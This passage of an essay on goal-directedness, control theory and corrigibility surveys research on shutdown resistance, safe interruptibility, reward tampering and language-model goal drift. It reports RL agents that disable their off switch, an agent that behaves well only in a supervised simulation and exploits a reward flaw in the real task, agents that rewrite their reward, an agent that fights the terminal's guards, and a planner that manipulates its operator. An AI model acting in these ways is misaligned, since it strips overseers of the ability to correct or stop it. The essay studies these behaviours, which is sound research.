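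A more basic limitation of their formula for persistence is that P can be calculated without disturbing anything, because the formula treats every position as one that a disturbance might have put the thing in. James's iron filings would score a perfect 1 on their way to an uncovered magnet, even though a card over the magnet could stop them.

*Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023) offers a physical explanation of why the range has limits. According to McShea's *field theory*, a larger structure around a goal-directed thing guides it, and he calls this structure a field. A sea turtle uses the earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where it hatched. If a current drags the turtle off course, the magnetic field can still guide it back. McShea and Babcock add the example of the dung beetle, which uses the Milky Way to roll its ball in a straight line at night. A bacterium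 following a food gradient recovers from a push only if it stays within the gradient, because outside it the bacterium has nothing to steer by.

This improves on leaving each observer to choose the range of disturbances, but it explains only why things recover from being in the wrong place. A torpedo with a jammed rudder misses even though the sound of the ship still surrounds it. A stop command also leaves the hospital robot within range of the signals it steers by.

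### Tests on language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested how well language models hold to a goal when software lets them take actions and shows them the results. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked to what extent a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

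In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an imprecise tool. Suppose that towers average 15 centimeters when blocks are chosen at random, the model's towers average 17, and they would average 18 if the model made full use of its measuring skill, which is tested separately. The model then scores 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 centimeters that its skill allows over random choice.

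In some of the harder tasks, each action had a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update had a 20 percent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In another test, the tower fell partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Most of the eight models fell short of the full score of 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of the job. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the scores reflect a general trait. But a weak model scores 1 if it does everything it can, so a high score does not mean a model usually reaches its goal.

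Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, but the model chose worse moves in mazes that were larger or had more walls. A useless key placed in the maze also distracted the model, which picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Three quarters of the model's mistaken moves in these mazes were toward the key.

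Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used human pressure as the disturbance instead of walls and keys. They gave models a fund's stock portfolio to manage and told them either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. News stories and emails from stakeholders then pressed for the opposite goal, without ordering the model to change. All four models drifted from their instructions to some degree, though much less when the instructions described the assigned goal as the "one and only goal". The researchers treated the emails as something to resist, but in a real fund, a complaint from the investors might be a good reason to change the goal.

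Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated this test with newer models. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, every model stuck to its goal through 30 rounds of pressure, which on its own would suggest that the problem was nearly solved. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and gave them the record of its trades. Several of them continued to drift, although they had resisted the same kind of pressure when they started from scratch. Only GPT-5.1 held steady in all such handovers.

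### Basins of attraction

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* broadly enough to cover builders, trees and computer programs. Such a system tends to move toward a small *target set* of states from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite disturbances, which Flint calls perturbations.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly replaces it with

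x − 0.004x(x² − 2)

In a program that estimates the square root of 2, the guess x starts at 1, moves to 1.004, and gradually rises to 1.414. If someone changes x to 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and x gradually falls back to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

Flint stressed that every basin has an edge, but the edge of this program's basin is closer than he thought. He wrote that the program recovers from any number someone puts in. However, if x becomes −1, the program settles at −1.414. If x becomes 100, the next value is about −3,899, and the numbers keep growing in magnitude.

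He measured robustness by how many kinds of change a system can absorb and how large those changes can be. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from any point on the slope, but a barrier stops it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together are more robust than the ball alone. But they are also fragile in a new way, because a tiny change to the robot's code could disable the robot or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

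A long review posted under the essay objected that this definition just restates a standard idea in mathematics. In dynamical systems theory, which studies how things change over time, an *attractor* is a set of states that a system tends toward from many starting points. Those starting points make up the attractor's basin. Flint had acknowledged the connection, and others see it as a strength. According to *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), Heylighen proposed in 2023 that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances do not push it out of its basin. He added that the system must be far from equilibrium, in order to exclude the ball in the bowl, whereas Flint counted a ball in a valley as a weak case.

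The reviewer also noticed that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing to the definition. If a disturbance leaves the system inside its basin, the system returns by definition, and if it doesn't, the definition does not imply that the system will return. This seems more damaging than the lack of novelty. Any system fits the description if the disturbances are chosen afterward to be the ones it recovered from, so the claim is informative only if someone names them before seeing the outcome.

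The reviewer also complained that the definition doesn't require learning, meaning the ability to steer toward a goal in many different environments without knowing in advance which one the agent is in. Without this requirement, the reviewer argued, a pandemic would count as the same kind of danger as an AI system, because bacteria also spread despite obstacles. The difference matters to anyone trying to stop such a system, because a system that can learn may overcome obstacles that nobody expected, not only those it was already equipped to handle.

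### From obstacles to the off switch

In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used Flint's definition to state an argument for AI risk. As AI systems become more general, people will use them for more and more valuable tasks. The systems will also become robust to more disturbances, possibly including attempts to turn them off. People could then end up with a system that strongly pursues something they did not want.

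Shah wrote only that this might happen. For it to happen, five things have to be true:

1. People build systems that reach their targets despite more and more kinds of disturbance.
2. Turning off such a system would keep it from its target, so the attempt is a disturbance.
3. Robustness to other disturbances spreads to attempts to turn the system off.
4. The system has some way of defeating the attempt.
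5. Its target is something people do not want.

The first premise is hard to doubt, since a hospital will pay more for a robot that can get around a blocked corridor. The second depends on how someone describes the target, as shown by the robot that delivers unless told to stop. The fourth is a real restriction. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a system needs enough different responses to hold its outcome steady, and his homeostat had none that could restore its own power. The fifth could be true of any system whose designers made a mistake.

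The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Robustness to one disturbance probably does spread to another when the two look the same to the system. Suppose cleaners keep unplugging the hospital robot's charger by accident, and the robot learns to push the plug back in. It will do the same when an engineer pulls out the plug to shut it down, because all it can detect is a loose plug.

If a stop command arrives on its own channel, the robot can tell it apart from a blocked corridor, so engineers can train the robot both to get around furniture and to obey the command. Flint's ball and robot are further evidence that robustness to one disturbance need not extend to others, since adding the robot helped against barriers but made the system vulnerable to changes in the robot's code. A more capable robot, however, might work out that a stop command prevents deliveries just as a locked door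 does. Some researchers argue that accepting correction is unnatural for any system that pursues a goal strongly.

Menon and colleagues raise a version of this worry, suggesting that models which resist drift may also lack *corrigibility*, the property that lets operators correct, modify or stop an AI system without it resisting or manipulating them. One of their experiments counts against this. They had each model pursue profits for 15 rounds, then rewrote its original instructions to call for lower emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to, although a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts usually switched.

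GPT-5.1, the model that best resisted drift, also changed course when its instructions changed. A model that follows its current instructions would do both. This is good evidence that a model can resist pressure from outsiders without resisting correction by operators. It is weaker evidence about shutdown, which, unlike a new goal, leaves the model with nothing to pursue.

### When the machine is too fast

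People can also lose control of a machine that does nothing to resist them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that making a machine does not guarantee that people can always interfere with it. He pointed out that a machine can act much faster than people can understand its actions, so we "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

Wiener saw stopping a machine as a feedback process. A person has to notice that something is wrong before he can correct it, so a working off switch is useless to someone who does not know that he needs it. Wiener compared such a person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his limbs.

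Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory would have stopped if he had told it to. In Shah's argument, a person tries to turn the system off and fails because the system is robust to the attempt. The factory owner does not try until it is too late, so his ruin does not depend on the third and fourth premises, which are that robustness spreads to attempts to turn the system off and that the system has a way to defeat them.

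Wiener also considered something closer to resistance. He compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have controlled their less intelligent Roman masters, and thought that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together. But his warning about speed does not depend on this comparison, and it applies to much simpler machines.

The two dangers call for different tests and different remedies. An engineer can test whether the hospital robot resists a stop command by pressing the button. The first robot would pass every time. But if it travels at 2 meters per second and a nurse takes four seconds to notice a patient on the floor and reach the button, the robot covers 8 meters before the command arrives. Making the robot slower would help the patient, but training it to be more obedient would not.

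## Can an agent be defined by how it responds to interventions?

Researchers can find out what goal a system pursues by intervening on it, much as pressing a robot's stop button shows whether it obeys a stop command. An *intervention* means setting a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside and seeing what else changes.

William Powers, a physicist and engineer by training, made this into a method for studying people and animals. In the foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989), the psychologist Richard Marken explains the observation behind it. Animals weave webs, build dams and migrate to the same places again and again, although they meet different disturbances each time. They can do this only by adjusting their movements to compensate. Powers thought this variation in movement was essential, whereas most psychologists had treated it as statistical noise. He concluded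 that animals control what they perceive rather than how they move, and that researchers should look for the controlled variables.

His *test for the controlled variable* has five steps:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Work out how far a disturbance would move that variable if the system did nothing about it.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure how far the variable actually moves.
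4. If it moves about as far as predicted, reject the guess and try another.
5. If it moves much less, find out what canceled the disturbance, and check that the system can sense the variable. Blocking the sense should end the control.

Powers liked to demonstrate this with two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter holds one end, and a volunteer holds the other and tries to keep the knot over a dot on the table. Suppose the bands are equally stretchy, so the knot stays halfway between the two hands. If the experimenter pulls his end 10 centimeters to the left and the volunteer does nothing, the knot moves 5 centimeters. If she moves her hand 9 centimeters to the right, the knot moves only half a centimeter, so she has canceled 90 percent of the disturbance.

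An experimenter who guessed that the subject was controlling the distance between their hands would have to reject that guess, because the distance would have grown by 10 centimeters if she had done nothing, and it grew by 19. But she might be keeping the knot a fixed distance from the edge of the table, which would look the same so far. Sliding the dot 3 centimeters would distinguish the two possibilities, because she will move the knot with the dot only if she is controlling the knot's position relative to it.

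The marble in a bowl mostly fails this test. A steady push holds it partway up the side, exactly where a physicist would predict from gravity and the slope, so there is no missing movement to explain. But this assumes the bowl is part of the surroundings. An observer who counts the bowl as part of the system can say that it cancels most of the push.

### Changing the rules instead

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different kind of intervention, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes. For example, a firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably set a new price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, however well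 it blocks the water.

Kenton and colleagues make this exact with *causal graphs*, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Its decision, D, is to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its position, X, matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility, U, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is therefore D → X → U.

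If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The same calculation for other values of p and q gives these results:

| Chance of moving as chosen (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | **70%** | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | **70%** |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | **70%** |
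| 0.25 | 0.1 | **70%** | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows p and q will choose left in the middle two rows. To show that the mouse's policy depends on p and q, Kenton and colleagues give every node an extra *mechanism variable*, which stands for the rule that governs the node. The mechanism variable for D is the mouse's policy, the one for X is p, and the one for U is q. Changing p or q changes the policy, so arrows run from the mechanism variables for X and U to the one for D.

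The mouse can adapt to a change only if it knows about it. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting the mouse in the same squares many times so that it can learn from earlier trials. It can adapt if an experimenter moves the cheese in every trial, but if he moves it only once, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse goes the usual way and misses it.

The mouse's policy depends on both the ice and the cheese, so these arrows do not yet show what the mouse wants. Kenton and colleagues separate the two by cutting connections. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse knows this, its policy stops depending on how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position was only a means. No connection leads out of U, so the mouse's response to q shows that U is its goal. As a further check, this response should disappear if the mouse's choice no longer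 affects anything.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and utilities under certain assumptions. The most demanding is that agents choose the best available policy in every situation, which real mice don't always do. Another is that no two agents have the same utility. If a person and a robot assistant share a utility, the procedure wrongly treats all their decisions as those of a single agent.

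### Where the two tests disagree

A thermostat passes Powers's test because it cancels most of the effect of an open window. But if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch on the cooler when the room falls below 20°C, making the room even colder. It does not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

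The mouse on the ice is the reverse case. It makes one move per trial, so it does not correct for a slip to the left. Powers's test would find no compensation within the trial, although the mouse would have chosen differently had it known that the ice was more slippery.

| System | Cancels disturbances while it runs? | Would have a different policy under different, known rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | No | No |
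| Thermostat | Yes | No |
| Mouse with one move on ice | No | Yes |
| Ashby's homeostat | Yes | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss the homeostat in detail, but it seems to meet their definition of an agent. When the operator reversed a connection, the machine changed its own settings until it was stable again.

Most AI systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, resemble the thermostat in this respect. Once trained, the policy would usually change only if someone retrained it. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as part of the agent, but generally not the trained policy alone. This is less clear for a language model that can read about a rule change and immediately act differently, without retraining. I think such a model counts as an agent on its own, at least for changes that someone can describe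 to it.

### From yes or no to a score

Kenton and colleagues' definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead scores how goal-directed a system is. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. To predict such a mouse, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it might have, and for each level take the most random policy that achieves it. The policy that predicts this mouse best also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. They then compare the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves with what a coin toss would give:

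(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable from the cheese's location.

MacDermott and colleagues also found a weakness in Kenton and colleagues' earlier definition. In this example, the earlier procedure detects an agent if the researcher labels the cheese's location as a mechanism variable, but not if the researcher labels it as an ordinary variable, even though nothing about the mouse or the cheese has changed. The new score does not depend on the label.

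But it has the opposite weakness, because it normally reflects only the conditions the researcher has observed. A toy that always rolls right, in a box where the cheese is always on the right, gets the full 0.69. Moving the cheese would reveal that the toy isn't following it, just as it would reveal an accidental success under Kenton and colleagues' definition. MacDermott and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest calculating the score under interventions too, which seems like the right fix. The score is also always zero for a goal the system cannot affect, so a lifelong search for the fountain of youth would score zero.

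Later researchers have tried to find out why a system falls short of its goal. Everitt and colleagues designed their 2025 score to separate a model's pursuit of a goal from its ability, which they thought measures like MacDermott and colleagues' had mixed together. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's from the internal activity of a model they tested in mazes. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. This helps to distinguish a model that pursues its goal weakly from one that is wrong about where the goal is.

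One comparison comes close to the causal test. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the door was removed, the same key was useless but still occasionally distracted the model. The model therefore adapted to a change in what its actions would achieve, though not completely.

Other researchers have reconsidered what counts as a system. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), whether a system adapts depends on a reference class that somebody has to choose. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted a version of this. If a researcher leaves the real utility out of the graph, their procedure labels its direct causes as utilities instead. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses mechanism variables to relate a detailed model to a coarser one, so that researchers can reason about the choice of detail. *Causal Information Exchange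 as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) starts with two interacting systems, and an observer decides which to call the agent. Random interventions on each system then show how it affects the other. These papers make the choices explicit, but an observer still has to make them.

### Three ways for a person to interfere

So far the experimenter has changed the mouse's world only to learn about the mouse. But people who interfere with a system usually want something from it. To get it, they can override the system's actions, change how the world responds to those actions, or change the system's objective.

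The graph D → X → U does not distinguish moving the cheese from changing the mouse's taste. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, someone may have moved most of the cheese to the left, or the mouse may have begun to prefer the square without cheese, and the calculation is the same either way. To tell these changes apart, the researcher needs another node, C, for whether the mouse gets the cheese. Moving the cheese then changes the rule for C, while changing the mouse's taste changes the rule for U.

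Suppose a person wants to keep the mouse out of the right-hand square, where it usually goes. The causal definition then predicts the following for a mouse that knows about the change before it chooses its policy:

| What the person does | What the mouse chooses | Where it usually ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides its action, so that it moves opposite to its choice three times in four | Left | Right, with the cheese |
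| Puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten | Left | Left, with the cheese |
| Makes it prefer the square without cheese | Left | Left, without the cheese |

The mouse adapts and makes the same choice in all three cases, but in the first it defeats the person's plan and in the others it does what he wanted. Adapting is therefore a sign of agency but not of resistance or cooperation. If the person made the change in a single trial without warning, the mouse would not change its policy in any of the cases, and it would choose right.

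The result also depends on how the person overrides the mouse. If he always puts it in the left-hand square, its choice makes no difference, so it has no reason to change. But if the mouse could hide from him beforehand, it would get more cheese by hiding. An override can remove the reason to resist in one decision while also creating a reason to resist in an earlier one.

People can also be the part of the world that responds. Kenton and colleagues consider a system that recommends content to users and is rewarded for predicted clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system would have no incentive to influence users' opinions, because its reward came from a model of the user instead of actual clicks. But if engineers build this model from past clicks, a change in how content affects people's opinions changes the model, and through it the system's policy. By the causal test, the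 system is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, whether or not anyone intended it.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels a node as a decision only if its policy responds to changes in the rule that determines some utility. A mouse that kept choosing the right-hand side even after its tastes changed would therefore be less like an agent on this account. This counts against the idea that an agent, by definition, keeps its current goal.

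In the test, the mouse already has its new taste when it chooses a policy. The definition therefore leaves open whether an agent would willingly accept a new goal, for example whether a mouse that still wants cheese would let someone change its taste.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Researchers have worked out in detail how to keep a system from adapting to only one kind of interference, overrides. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the job, an outdoor trip is worth only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in. Another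 robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy, not as an event in its environment. A learning system is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually acts optimally on the assumption that it will not be interrupted again.

Some common learning methods already have this property. In a simplified version of the example, the robot can sort a box for a reward of 0.6 or step outside for no immediate reward. Once outside, it either carries in a box for a reward of 1 or, half the time, gets carried back for 0. *Q-learning* values the step outside by the best action available next, which is worth 1, so the robot goes out. *Sarsa* uses the action that actually follows, so it values the step at 0.5 and the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change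 fixes Sarsa by having it learn, during an interruption, from the action it would have chosen.

They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that can learn to do well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Nobody could build this agent, but it is still a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent learner must come to resist interruption.

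*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to many other ways of changing an agent's actions and tested four learning methods. In one test, a supervisor might stop the agent before it reached its goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa like the repaired one did not disable the switch. Ordinary Sarsa did, as did an evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward.

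The causal definition needs qualifying because a system can adapt to some interventions and not others. A Q-learning system adapts its policy when someone moves the reward, so it behaves like an agent in that respect, but it does not adapt to a rule about overrides. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents always choose the best policy, which makes this selective adaptation easy to miss. Designers can partly choose which changes in the world a system will respond to.

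A training method that ignores changes to an agent's actions can do harm, because it ignores them whether they come from a supervisor or from damage the agent has done to itself. Langlois and Everitt also put a bottle of whisky on the agent's path. Drinking it earned a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random. With the two methods whose agents left the off switch alone, the agents drank the whisky. With the two whose agents disabled the switch, they avoided it.

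In a third test, agents could do a task properly or exploit a flaw in its rewards. Before an agent could exploit the flaw in the real task, a supervisor checked what it would do in a simulation. The evolution strategy learned to do the task properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, and the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt reasonably prefer Q-learning's behavior, because it shows the supervisor that the rewards are wrong.

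Safe interruptibility has other limits. The proof for Q-learning requires a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and a system that keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions that always succeeded could prevent this exploration, so the button has to fail sometimes, though less and less often. On one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong give, with its constant set to 1, the button would still fail about 7 percent of the time after a million steps. They were also unsure whether the result could extend to methods that search directly for a good policy. The evolution strategy's behavior suggests that it does not extend automatically. This matters because companies train language models partly with methods that adjust the policy directly.

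A safely interruptible robot also has no reason to protect the button that interrupts it. If the quickest way to the boxes is over the control panel, it may crush the panel even if it is not trying to avoid interruption. Because it learns nothing from being carried in out of the rain, someone has to keep carrying it in. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, therefore treats safe interruptibility as only one part of corrigibility.

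Sometimes people want a system to take an interruption into account. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a system that is shut down at two o'clock every night. It should prepare for the shutdown without trying to prevent it, and they suggest that this may need a completely different solution. A hospital robot that acted as if no shutdown were coming might set out with a patient's medicine at one minute to two and be shut down before delivering it.

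## Is changing a system's target the same as disturbing it?

A guest who finds a room too warm in winter can open a window or turn down the thermostat. If he opens the window, the heater runs harder and cancels most of the cooling. If he turns the thermostat down from 20°C to 16°C, the heater stays off until the room has cooled to 16°C.

Ashby built this difference into his game between a regulator and a disturbance. He added a *controller*, who decides whether the regulator should produce *a*, *b* or *c*. The regulator then has two independent inputs, the controller's orders and the disturbance's moves. If the controller orders the series *a*, *b*, *a*, *c*, *c*, *a*, then a perfect regulator produces it whatever the disturbance does, so the outcome depends only on the controller's orders.

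Ashby concluded that perfect regulation gives the controller complete control, even though a system that is hard to push off course may sound hard to steer.

In one of his exercises, the controller is to send 20 bits of information a second to the outcome. The disturbance produces 5 bits a second, but only 2 of them would reach the outcome if the regulator did nothing. By the law of requisite variety, the regulator needs at least 20 bits a second from the controller but may need only 2 bits a second about the disturbance, because the surroundings absorb the rest.

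*Semantic Control Systems* (Joslyn, 1995) separates two meanings of "control". In ordinary speech, one thing controls another by limiting what it can do, as a valley limits where a ball can roll. In control theory, a system controls a variable by actively holding it steady while conditions change, as if the ball stayed at one point on the slope while the valley changed shape. Ashby's result connects the two meanings. The guest can control the room in the ordinary sense because the thermostat controls its temperature in the control-theory sense.

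### Why one gain does both jobs

Suppose it is 0°C outdoors and the heater's output rises with the gap between the dial and the room. Let y be the room's temperature, r the dial's setting, u the heater's output and d a disturbance, such as sunshine (positive) or an open window (negative). Then

y = P(u + d)

u = C(r − y)

P is the number of degrees the room warms for each unit of heat. C is the *gain*, the amount of heat the thermostat supplies for each degree of error. Putting the second equation into the first gives (1 + PC)y = PCr + Pd, so

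y = [PC/(1 + PC)] r + [P/(1 + PC)] d

With P = 1, the results for two gains are:

| Gain (C) | Room temperature (y) | Effect of turning the dial up 10 degrees | Effect of sunshine worth 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9r + 0.1d | +9 | +1 |
| 99 | 0.99r + 0.01d | +9.9 | +0.1 |

A higher gain reduces the effect of sunshine on the room's temperature and also makes that temperature follow the dial setting more closely. With a gain of 9, a setting of 20°C still produces only 18°C, though a regulator that also adds up its error over time can close this gap. Delays limit the gain in real systems, because a loop that corrects too strongly overshoots, as Wiener's rudder does.

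The heater reacts in the same way to a new target and a disturbance because it responds only to the gap between dial and room. Turning the dial up 10 degrees widens that gap just as much as a draft that would otherwise cool the room by 10 degrees. With a gain of 9, the heater adds 9 units of heat in both cases. The room ends up 9 degrees warmer after the dial change but 1 degree colder after the draft. So the two changes have the same effect on the gap but opposite effects on the temperature. Ashby made the general point that a regulator that keeps the difference between two quantities at zero forces one to copy the other.

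Telephone engineers relied on this. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes how Harold Black of Bell Laboratories designed amplifiers for undersea cables, whose vacuum tubes weakened every year and might have to last twenty years without maintenance. He gave the amplifiers far more gain than they needed and used negative feedback to cancel most of it. In the loop above, if aging halved the gain from 99 to 49.5, the share of the signal that got through would fall only from 99 to 98 percent. The caller's voice is the changing target, like the dial, and circuit noise is the disturbance, like the draft.

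Powers, who repaired control systems during the Second World War, describes a motorized gun that shows both effects. If someone pushes down on the barrel, it hardly moves, because the motor pushes back as soon as the barrel deviates slightly. But the operator can swing the barrel around by turning a knob with two fingers.

Fighting such a system instead of turning its dial wastes a lot of effort. Suppose the guest leaves the dial at 20°C and brings in an air conditioner set to 10°C, with the same gain of 9. The room settles at about 14°C, with the heater supplying 52 units of heat and the air conditioner removing 38. The heater could have held that temperature alone with 14 units. If both machines have a gain of 99, the room is less than a degree warmer, but their combined output rises from 90 units to 990. Powers thought human conflicts became violent for this reason, since people are the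 best control systems there are and treat each other's efforts as disturbances. That leaves out a lot about why people fight, but it is a good reason to look for a way to change a system's target before opposing it.

### When another loop sets the dial

The guest's dial may not be the final authority. Suppose an office building has a central computer that turns each thermostat up when its room is colder than the building's target, R, and down when the room is warmer. To keep the algebra simple, let the thermostat be perfect, so that y = r. If the computer has a gain of 9 and a person adds an adjustment, a, to the dial, then

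r = 9(R − y) + a

Since y = r, this gives 10y = 9R + a, or

y = 0.9R + 0.1a

If the guest turns the dial down 5 degrees, the room cools by only half a degree, because the computer turns the dial back up by 4.5. If a manager instead lowers the target R by 5 degrees, the room cools by 4.5.

The thermostat works as before and still follows its dial. An engineer who tested it on a bench would correctly report that anyone can set it. But when a guest turns the dial in this building, that changes the thermostat's target and also counts as a disturbance to the computer.

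Powers thought the nervous system was built from loops like these. At the lowest level, he counted 600 to 800 small control systems, each holding the sensed strain in one tendon at a target set from above. Higher systems act on the world only by changing the targets of lower ones. If a signal from above skipped a level, the systems it skipped would cancel its effect as a disturbance.

He also pointed out that nobody can directly set one of these targets in another person. An experimenter who wants a volunteer to keep a pointer on a mark has to explain the task and persuade him to adopt it. If the volunteer decides to keep the pointer an inch to the left of the mark, he will push back when the experimenter pushes it toward the mark.

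Powers proposed his hierarchy as a way the brain could be arranged, not as an established fact about neurons. But the arithmetic holds for any two loops arranged this way, so an operator needs to know whether a higher loop is holding the dial in place.

### A planner that expects the change

The building's computer acts only after the guest has turned the dial. A system that can predict the change could act beforehand. Suppose a planner has to run the heating for ten hours. The dial is at 20°C, and the planner predicts that the operator will turn it to 16°C after five hours. It can prevent this by spending the first hour locking the dial, but it cannot heat the room during that hour. It gets one point for every hour the room is on target. The best plan depends on how the planner counts the points:

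| How the planner scores a future hour | Leave the dial alone | Lock the dial |
|---|---|---|
| By the present target, expecting the change | 5 | **9** |
| By the present target, planning as if the dial will not change | **10** | 9 |
| By whatever the dial shows in that hour | **10** | 9 |

All three planners would keep the room at 20°C equally well if nobody touched the dial. Only the planner that predicts a change to the dial and still scores outcomes by the old target has a reason to lock it.

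*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) works through the same three designs in a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but by mistake its *reward function*, the rule that gives it points, starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the rule. The agent can also step on certain tiles to change the rule itself. The paper derives what each ideal agent would do:

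- An agent that scores by the present rule and expects the correction avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that scores by the present rule but ignores the coming correction passes the user and ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.
- An agent that scores by whatever rule is in force changes the rule so that both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collects both.

The last agent takes over the dial instead of defending its old target. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a starker case (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). People set an agent's reward function through an input terminal, and the current function gives one point per paperclip. In one step, the agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a new function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points even if it makes none. The agent scores the second option so much higher that it would fight the people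 guarding the terminal even with a 1 percent chance of winning.

The paper's remedy is to have the agent plan as if the terminal will always show what it shows now. Under that assumption, typing in the enormous reward would gain the agent nothing and lose it 10 paperclips. When people enter a new function, the agent uses it in its next plan. For example, they might first reward the agent for every smiling person, find that it hands out drugs that make people smile, and then exclude people on those drugs from the reward.

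This agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it may still want the terminal's metal for paperclips. The paper suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. This precaution is sensible, but it covers only the uses of the terminal that somebody has thought of.

### What this means for corrigibility

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a capable AI would not by default let its developers change its goals if it could stop them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that such an agent treats the people who set and enforce its goal as one more variable to shape. The planner that locks the dial behaves as both sources describe, and the rule-changing agents also behave as *The Veto Variable* describes. But neither conclusion follows from pursuing a target well, because the planner that ignores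 the coming change pursues the same target and leaves the dial alone. *The Veto Variable* also reports that certain designs remove the incentive to shape the people who set and enforce the goal.

So the useful question about corrigibility is whether the target comes from outside the system or is controlled by the system itself. In the office building, R comes from outside, while the computer controls the dial, so the manager can easily redirect the system but the guest can hardly redirect it at all.

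A target also has to stay outside the system's influence. Ashby assumed that the controller's orders were independent of everything else, but a system may be able to influence the person who gives them. A planner that scores itself by the dial could persuade the operator that 12°C is healthy, because 12°C is easier to maintain, and still follow every setting he chose. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions *without inappropriately influencing them*, and the second condition rules this planner out.
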